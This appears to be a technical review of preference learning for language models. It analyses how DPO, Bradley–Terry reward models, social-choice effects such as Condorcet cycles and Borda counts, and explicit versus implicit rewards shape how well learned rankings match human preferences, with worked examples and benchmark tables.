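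$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big],$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the model's. Geometrically this is a projection. The policy can express only some reward functions, and DPO picks the one closest to the true reward, with distance weighted by the number of comparisons. If the policy can express the true reward, every term is zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, improving the fit on one pair may worsen it on another, and the counts determine which pairs DPO gets right.

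The paper illustrates this with three responses and no prompt. Response A has a true reward of 1, B has 2 and C has 0, so the correct order is B, A, C. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third. With a uniform reference model, the implicit reward and the policy's probabilities always rank the responses in the same order.

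| Comparison | True reward difference | Raters who agree | DPO's reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 73% | $\beta\theta$ |
| B over A | 1 | 73% | $-2\beta\theta$ |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | $-\beta\theta$ |

A positive $\theta$ ranks A above C correctly but gets both comparisons with B wrong. A negative $\theta$ does the opposite. No value of $\theta$ gives the correct order of all three.

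Write $t = \beta\theta$. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$n_{AC}\big[\sigma(t) - 0.73\big] + 2n_{AB}\big[\sigma(2t) - 0.27\big] + n_{BC}\big[\sigma(t) - 0.12\big] = 0.$$

If raters compared A with C 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, the solution is $t = 0.40$. If they compared each pair 10 times, it is $t = -0.43$. The table shows the resulting policies, whose published probabilities match $\beta = 1$.

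| Comparisons (AB, BC, AC) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the unequal counts, DPO puts the best response last and produces a policy with a lower average reward than the untrained one. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimisation causes this. With equal counts, DPO puts B first and raises the average reward, but it puts C ahead of A, although A has the higher reward.

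The equation also shows that $\theta$ changes sign when $n_{AC}$ exceeds $2n_{AB} + 1.65\,n_{BC}$. If A is compared with B 5 times and B with C 5 times, 19 comparisons of A with C are enough to put A ahead of B.

The failure doesn't show up in accuracy on the training data. The policy that puts B last agrees with the majority on the pair A and C, which makes up 50 of the 60 comparisons, so its accuracy at matching the majority is 83%. A policy that puts B first would score 17%. This is consistent with the square-root bound, which weights accuracy by the same counts as the loss. A test set with the same mix of pairs wouldn't reveal the failure either, but a test that weighted the three pairs equally would, as would the responses that the policy generates.

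### Does the example carry over to large networks?

In this example, DPO reaches the same wrong order at any $\beta$, because the margins depend only on the product $\beta\theta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\theta$ is 4 and the policy gives A a probability of 98%.

The general analysis in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* relies on an approximation. It treats the set of rewards that a policy can express as flat near the reference model, which becomes more accurate as $\beta$ grows and the policy moves less. Developers often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or below, but the approximation is rough even at $\beta = 1$ in the three-response example, where it puts the RLHF optimum at $\theta = -0.5$ and the exact optimum is close to −1. The paper's comparison with RLHF and the theory behind AuxDPO, its proposed fix, are therefore less well supported at the values of $\beta$ used in practice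 than the projection result, which holds for any $\beta$.

The number of parameters also complicates the comparison. Even an eight-billion-parameter model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't express every reward function. But it usually has far more parameters than there are pairs in its training data, so it may be able to fit every training pair separately. In that case, the limited number of parameters forces no trade-off among those pairs, though it could still affect how the model ranks other responses.

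A large network may behave more like the small example when training is short, because updates on other pairs then cause most of the change in a pair's log-ratio. Features that many responses share, such as length or tone, could act like a small number of parameters. If longer answers win most comparisons, the model may learn to favour length and get the wrong order where the shorter answer is better. DPO models tend to follow style on *RM-Bench*, which would fit this explanation, although those scores concern the policy's own probabilities.

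The paper's experiments on language models don't settle this question. They train between 25% and 100% of the layers in Qwen3 0.6B and in Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of layers trained, with smaller gains above 75%. Too little capacity would explain the lower accuracy with fewer trained layers, but so would slower learning in general. The accuracy measure compares the responses' log-probabilities under the tuned model, so it is closer to ranking accuracy than to reward accuracy. The experiments also don't vary how often raters compared each kind of response, the factor that reverses the order in the example.

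*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives another small example, in which the policy has two parameters. DPO returns the reference model for every $\beta$, while RLHF finds a better policy because its reward model is not limited to what the policy can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that this case relies on an unusually symmetric reward. Both examples prove that the failure is possible but don't show how common it is in large models.

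More parameters wouldn't remove every effect of the counts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three responses, in which DPO learns from the pooled votes of users who want different things. DPO ranks the responses roughly by how often each beats the others in the data, so the ranking depends on which responses the data contain. Raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

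## What ordering do pairwise comparisons contain?

In the last example, DPO's ranking of two responses depended on how often a third appeared in the data, because the users who voted wanted different things. Ranking accuracy can't detect this kind of problem because it treats every recorded label as correct, even when no single order fits them all. In that case, a low score may partly reflect the data rather than the training.

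### The preferences that a dataset encodes

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and don't assume that hidden scores produced it. They treat each item as a draw from a distribution $P$ over prompts, preferred responses and dispreferred responses. For two responses to the same prompt, the preference that the data encode is

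$$\omega(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y_1, y_2)}{P(x, y_1, y_2) + P(x, y_2, y_1)},$$

where $P(x, y_1, y_2)$ is the probability of an item in which $y_1$ is the preferred response. If A beats B in 30 items and loses in 10, the encoded preference for A is 75%. If no item compares A with C, the data encode nothing about that pair, and any order a model gives them comes from generalisation.

A Bradley–Terry score can represent these preferences if and only if each response has a positive number $h$ such that $P(x, y_1, y_2)/P(x, y_2, y_1) = h(x,y_1)/h(x,y_2)$ for every compared pair. The score is then $\log h$. Pukdee and colleagues show that such numbers exist if the preferred response is drawn from a good source and the dispreferred response is drawn independently from a bad one. A response that is three times as common in the good source as in the bad one then has a score of $\log 3$,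 or about 1.1. The two responses are not independent if, for example, someone writes the preferred response by editing the dispreferred one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a sign that Bradley–Terry may not fit.

That sign can appear even when a score represents the preferences perfectly. Suppose raters who follow Bradley–Terry exactly compare randomly drawn responses. The chance that an item has $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ is then proportional to $e^{r(y_1)}/(e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)})$ times the chance of drawing the pair. The denominator involves both responses, so the two aren't independent. This is consistent with the theorem, because its converse guarantees only that *some* independent dataset encodes the same preferences.

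When no set of scores fits the preferences, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss returns a weighted projection. This also happens with a restricted policy class, but here it happens even when the model can give every response any score. To test this, Pukdee and colleagues altered a synthetic Bradley–Terry distribution so that no set of scores fitted it but the closest set stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came within about 0.1 of the target for both distributions. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original distribution and 6.6 for the altered one. More data brought the learned scores closer to the best available ones, but could not remove the error caused by representing the altered preferences with scores.

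### How many comparisons a ranking needs

If a suitable score exists, two properties determine how easily a model can learn the order from a limited sample. The first is the true margin between two responses, which is the difference between their scores. An estimated margin has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true margin, so a less accurate estimate can still order two responses correctly if their scores are far apart.

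The other property is connectivity. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups. Adding 100 to the scores of both C and D leaves the fit unchanged, so the data don't determine whether A is better than C. Comparing B with C links the groups, although the estimate for A against C then includes the errors from both the A-B and B-C comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks with a connectivity degree $\lambda$. For any two scoring functions the model could learn, they divide how much the functions differ on the compared pairs by how much they differ across the test responses, and $\lambda$ is the smallest such ratio. If $\lambda$ is zero, functions that agree on the comparisons may still disagree about the test responses. Datasets with only one pair per prompt depend on networks sharing features across responses, which means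 a comparison for one prompt can inform the ranking for another.

Their guarantee combines the two properties. With high probability, for every $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \Pr\big(|\text{true margin}| \geq k\big) - \frac{D\, C_n}{k^2 \lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C_n$ measures the complexity of the model relative to the number of comparisons $n$. If $C_n$ shrinks with the square root of $n$, as it often does, halving the margin takes 16 times as many comparisons to keep the last term the same, and halving the connectivity takes four times as many.

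In one set of synthetic experiments, a two-layer network learned to rank 16 items. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially when comparisons were few. Making the dispreferred responses nearly always very bad or nearly always very good lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

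They also trained a linear score on frozen features from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. All the tests used UltraFeedback responses that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
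| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its connectivity with the test data. But four datasets are too few to give strong evidence that margin and connectivity explain the results, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it matches the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF even scores slightly above HH-RLHF with a lower margin and lower connectivity, though the difference is small enough to be noise. A single scoring model labelled the test pairs, so the test also doesn't capture disagreement between people.

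### A consistent order is not enough

Suppose 20% of raters know that A is better than B and B is better than C, and the other 80% choose at random. On every pair, 60% of raters then choose the better response. The majority votes rank the responses consistently, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the vote shares. A 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If A leads B and B leads C by this amount, A must lead C by $2\log 1.5 \approx 0.81$, which implies that 69% of raters prefer A to C rather than 60%.

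*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses a weaker definition of a reward model, which requires only that the scores put the responses in the right order. Transitive preferences can always be represented under this definition. Bradley–Terry also requires each probability to be determined by a difference in scores, and the preferences here don't meet that requirement.

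Wills and colleagues measure the failure with what they call the triangle-curl. Let $f^*(y_1, y_2)$ be the true log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$. The curl of three responses is

$$f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$ is its average square over randomly drawn triples. Bradley–Terry requires every curl to be zero. The converse also holds, because if every curl is zero, the log-odds of each response against one fixed response can serve as its score. In the example the curl is $0.41 + 0.41 - 0.41 = 0.41$.

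If a model can learn any score, its lowest possible excess loss is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$, this minimum is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. A larger network can't remove this part of the loss, unlike the part that comes from the model's limits.

In the example, the best Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons gives these probabilities:

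| Comparison | Raters who agree | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 57% |
| B over C | 60% | 57% |
| A over C | 60% | 63% |

The fitted order is correct. Wills and colleagues draw responses independently, so only two ninths of triples contain A, B and C, and the triangle-curl is about 0.037. Their upper bound on the excess loss is then 0.0015, very close to the actual value. For that much excess loss, their other bound allows accuracy to fall short by up to 5.5 points, but there is no shortfall here. Triangle-curl thus measures how badly a score fits the strength of preferences, and it can be positive even when the score recovers the order perfectly.

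Nobody seems to know how large it is in real preference data. Estimating it directly requires repeated votes on all three pairs of a triple, which datasets with one verdict per pair don't provide. Wills and colleagues leave such estimators to future work. Their analysis also excludes pairs on which all raters would agree, because these have infinite log-odds.

### Majority cycles

With as few as three raters, there may be no order that agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Any order of A, B and C agrees with at most five of the nine votes, or 56%, while a predictor that treats each pair separately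 could match six, or 67%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives all three responses the same score.

How often cycles occur depends on the raters. If each of three raters picks an order of three responses at random, a cycle occurs one time in 18. Sixty responses can be split into 20 non-overlapping triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 68%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a similar proof, from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast. But real raters don't choose at random. They agree that many answers are bad, and a cycle among a few good answers leaves most other pairs in a clear order.

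Dong and colleagues add that a reward model can hide a cycle by failing to distinguish between responses. A reward model turns each response into a list of features and computes the score from that list, so responses with identical features get identical scores. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from preferences that the features don't distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from the remaining preferences that no score can fit. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles.

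The paper's example is a cycle of three responses, each preferred to the next by two to one. If the features don't distinguish two of the responses, the average preference available to the model is 50% on every pair, and all of the excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

The total loss doesn't change in the example. More generally, richer features can't raise the lowest possible loss on the full preference distribution under the nesting assumption that Dong and colleagues use. Under this assumption, richer features can distinguish everything that the poorer ones could, so a model with richer features can still produce every score that was available before. In tests on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, however, they found that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.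 Something other than the loss of the best possible score must explain that, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores.

### Why the fitted order can differ from the majority's

Even without a cycle, pooling votes can produce an order that the majority rejects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against the others. When the loss is lowest, each response's predicted win probabilities against all the others add up to the same total as its observed vote shares, apart from the effect of a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher observed total.

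*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five voters rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to zero, so the majority's order is blue, red, green. But red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these 15 votes puts red first, with 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

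| Comparison | Votes | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The score accounts for red's unanimous win over green partly by raising red above blue. The fitted order matches 10 of the 15 votes, while the majority's order matches 11.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls the result counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank blue last. Borda's dependence on the other options is harder to defend. If green is removed from the data, blue beats red, although nobody's preference between them has changed. The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If blue's three supporters falsely rank red last, blue wins with six votes to green's five and red's four.

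Such conflicts can also come from sources other than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a vote but isn't included in the model's input "hidden context". In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so a model trained on both parts combines two standards without any input indicating which one applied.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can learn any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that scores linear in fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. In DPO, the result applies to the implicit reward, not the policy's own ranking.

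### What pooling costs in user satisfaction

A vote records which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much satisfaction can be lost as a result. In their model, each user assigns each response $y$ a value $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 and votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(b\,[u(y_1) - u(y_2)])$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $b$, but this is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users to the average value that the method's policy gives them.

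Suppose $b = 5$, and 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Nearly all of the first group vote for A, and about 62% of the second group vote against it, so the votes between A and any other response split evenly. Votes between two other responses also split evenly. A has a higher average value (0.20) than the other responses (0.08), but the data don't reflect this difference.

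With one vote per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$ when there are many responses. Borda's distortion is higher than this bound, but at most the square of the bound.

| $b$ | Chance of voting for a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
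| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF matches Borda only when no constraint keeps the policy near the reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that with a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $b$, as can that of DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their setting. In their construction, raters mostly compare A and B with a third response, C, and rarely with each other. The fitted scores are then accurate for comparisons with C but rank A and B in the wrong order. The reference model almost never produces C, so under the KL limit the policy has to choose between A and B based on that wrong order.

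These are worst cases for a single prompt and unlimited data. Drawing the compared responses from the reference model would rule out this construction, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case.

Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would recover some of the missing information. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that datasets increasingly include grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", which standard Bradley–Terry training ignores.

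### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Disagreement between raters also limits how often any model can match individual votes, even if a score represents the preferences perfectly. The highest possible match rate is the average size of the majority, and the rate at which two raters agree gives a range for it. If two raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the highest possible match rate is between $a$ and $\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big)/2$. It is at the bottom of this range when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the top when the majority is the same size on every pair.

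Rafailov and colleagues measured one of the agreement rates below, for summaries, and Korbak and colleagues cite the other two from RLHF projects.

| Agreement between two raters | Ceiling on accuracy against single votes |
|---|---|
| 65% | 65–77% |
| 68% | 68–80% |
| 72% | 72–83% |

A model that matches 75% of human votes may therefore have learned nearly everything that can be learned from them. The ceiling doesn't explain ranking accuracies of 50–56%, which are well below all three ranges. It also doesn't apply when one model labels all the pairs, as in the tests by Pukdee and colleagues, or when the target is the verdict of a large majority. A model could in principle match all of those majority verdicts unless they form a cycle.

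### Giving up the single order

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed, needs no score for each response. It works directly with the probabilities that raters prefer one response to another and looks for a policy that does well against every rival:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \Pr\big(y \succ y'\big), \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi',$$

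where both policies must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference model. The two sides have the same options, so the solution wins at least half the time on average against any permitted rival. With no KL limit, this policy always answers "blue" in the colour example, because blue beats each alternative. In the three-way cycle it gives each response with probability one third.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion in the table, regardless of which pairs raters compare or what the reference model is. RLHF has a much weaker guarantee in their setting. But the method uses the same votes, so it can't find response A in the example where every vote splits evenly. It also returns a policy without a ranking, which is of little use for scoring given texts.

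Defenders of scalar rewards have two main replies. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many standards of social choice theory. Their answer, as Dong and colleagues summarise it, is that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is easiest to see when the data include one vote on every pair. A response that wins all its comparisons then has the highest Borda count, and if the votes form a consistent order, the Borda counts follow it. But the "majority" in that case is one person, and other raters might have voted differently. A model that generalises across similar prompts also pools many people's votes, so Borda and the majority can conflict again.

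The other option is to keep the score and change the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* studies a setting in which the voters are principles such as helpfulness, each represented by a direction in feature space. According to Dong and colleagues, reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss in this setting can make the reward agree with both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. When the majorities form a cycle, a scalar reward still contradicts at least one of them.

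It is also uncertain how far theorems about voting apply to language models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between the two settings affect what the classic results mean for RLHF. For instance, voters usually choose from a fixed list, while a language model has to generalize from the votes to responses nobody compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers Nash learning as one of several alternatives to pooled rewards, and describes some of the links to social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

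## Do separate reward models recover the ranking better?

Rafailov and colleagues' paper on DPO left open how well a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar data, compared with learning from an explicit reward. RLHF uses separate networks to score responses and to write them, while DPO uses one for both. If combining the two jobs reduces accuracy, a separate reward model trained on the same pairs should recover more of the annotators' ranking than DPO does.

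### Three scores from the same pairs

One set of preference data can produce three different scores for a response: an explicit reward model's output, DPO's implicit reward, and the log-probability under a policy trained with RLHF.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit reward models can share the same starting network, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model takes the representation of the complete response, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The implicit reward depends on the log-probabilities of the individual tokens.

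The RLHF policy trains on its own responses, scored by the reward model, rather than on the annotated pairs. It will almost never generate most of the annotated responses, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of updates on other text. Even a reward model that ranks every annotated pair correctly therefore doesn't directly train the policy to rank them correctly.

The reference model is a second obstacle, because its larger ranking errors can remain even in an optimal RLHF policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that the implicit reward of such a policy would still rank responses in the reward model's order. But real training does not reach the exact optimum, and may be furthest from it on responses that the policy never samples. The low ranking accuracies of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT are therefore not evidence that their reward models were poor.

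### Accuracy on held-out and unfamiliar pairs

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of reward by training both on the same data. The experiments used three starting models and three datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

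| Starting model | Training data | Held-out: implicit | Held-out: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
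| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

On held-out pairs, the explicit and implicit rewards both average about 77% accuracy. On the other datasets, the explicit reward is more accurate in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward also fits the training pairs about as well as the explicit one, but give no figures.

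The Gemma 2B model trained on Arena is an exception to this pattern. Its implicit reward ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better than the explicit reward did (67.0% against 66.2%) and had a higher average on *RewardBench* (60.1% against 56.3%). When the training data was HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 6 or 7 points higher than the implicit one on *RewardBench*.

Unfamiliar data can differ from the training data in its prompts, responses or both, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. In one test they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. In another they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests.

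Whether a reward is explicit or implicit seems to matter much less than whether pairs are ranked by a reward or by the policy's own probabilities. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, both kinds of reward score between 70% and 76%, while the length-normalised probabilities of the four tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested score 51–53%. Those four are not the models used for the reward scores, and most of them may not have trained on HH-RLHF, but the gap is far larger than any in the table.

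### Do implicit rewards depend on exact wording?

Razin and colleagues propose that the gap arises because implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response, while explicit rewards depend more on its meaning. They analyze how one training step changes the reward of a response that isn't in the training data.

To make this tractable, they hold the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. For an explicit reward model, a step on one training pair then changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ by

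$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\;\bar h \cdot (h_w - h_l),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the reward margin of the training pair, and $\bar h$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the new, preferred and dispreferred responses. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the dispreferred one's. Its wording makes no difference except through that representation.

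In a language model, the final layer has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose training teaches the model to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". This raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", but it doesn't change the weights for "Sure" and "Nope". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove this for any pair of one-token responses that don't occur in the training data. If ties get half credit, the implicit reward's accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes".

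With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie, because training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the alternatives at that position, including its synonyms. For one-token answers to the same prompt, this effect cancels out between the preferred and dispreferred response. In longer answers the contexts differ, so it may not cancel.

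Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred ones that disagreed, and trained all the parameters of four small models. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so training had reversed the order. But with only eight responses in the data, a model can easily learn to rely on exact phrases, which is harder with real datasets.

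They then trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on ordinary data. One set learned from UltraFeedback and the other from RewardMATH, a benchmark of mathematical solutions. The table gives average reward accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
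| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from *RewardBench* | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation best. The implicit reward was nearly perfect on held-out RewardMATH pairs and close to guessing on another set of mathematics problems, while the explicit reward transferred without loss. (The two sets could differ in more than wording.)

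The UltraFeedback results fit this explanation less well. If the implicit reward relied more on exact tokens, it should have fallen more under paraphrasing and translation, but it fell only 4.4 points while the explicit reward fell 8.7. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out responses already use different words from the training responses, so the implicit reward was at a disadvantage before any paraphrasing.

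After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was also 10 points better on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues don't explain. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where a Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one. The two groups also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, while Lin and colleagues found less than 3 for every model. The difference between explicit and implicit rewards thus varies, and seems to depend on the models, the test and possibly the training settings.

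### Does a model have to write good answers to recognise them?

The gap may also arise because recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one. An implicit reward comes from a model that also writes text, so the model might have to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them.

Razin and colleagues show that a policy can rank correct responses above incorrect ones even if it rarely generates correct ones. A policy can give every correct response a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct response once in $10^{30}$ attempts, such a policy may still need about $5 \times 10^{25}$ attempts to produce one.

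An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start, confirmed this. On new networks, a model with one billion parameters distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy using the implicit reward and 98.0% using the explicit one. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward never generated a valid route.

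The implicit reward also differs from the explicit one in using the hidden representations at every token and subtracting the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on the representations of all tokens, and implicit ones without a reference model, but neither change explained the gap in accuracy.

### Results on recent benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* and *RMGAP* are harder tests than most held-out sets because a model must pick the best of several plausible responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually gives the model one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model in its results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%, but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. It has eight billion parameters and scores higher than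 Google's much more general Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets 79.5% as a judge.

A reward model that scores well on one benchmark can score much lower on another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four answers in different styles for each question, then changed the prompt so that only one style fitted. For example, a request for a legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. A reward model built on Qwen3 8B, from the same family as the *RewardBench 2* leader, picks the right one of four answers 78.4% of the time on *RewardBench 2* and 49.2% on *RMGAP*. People inspected only a fifth of these generated items, so errors in the benchmark may account for some of the difference.

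Zhou and Li also compare an explicit reward model with a DPO model from the same family, Tulu 3 8B. On pairs of responses, where guessing scores 50%, the reward model is right 62.7% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. This agrees with the earlier studies, but Zhou and Li don't establish that the two models trained on the same pairs, so other differences in training could contribute to the gap.

### When does each method have the advantage?

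*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares, in theory, the policies that RLHF and DPO would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. How the two compare depends on what the networks can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
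| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

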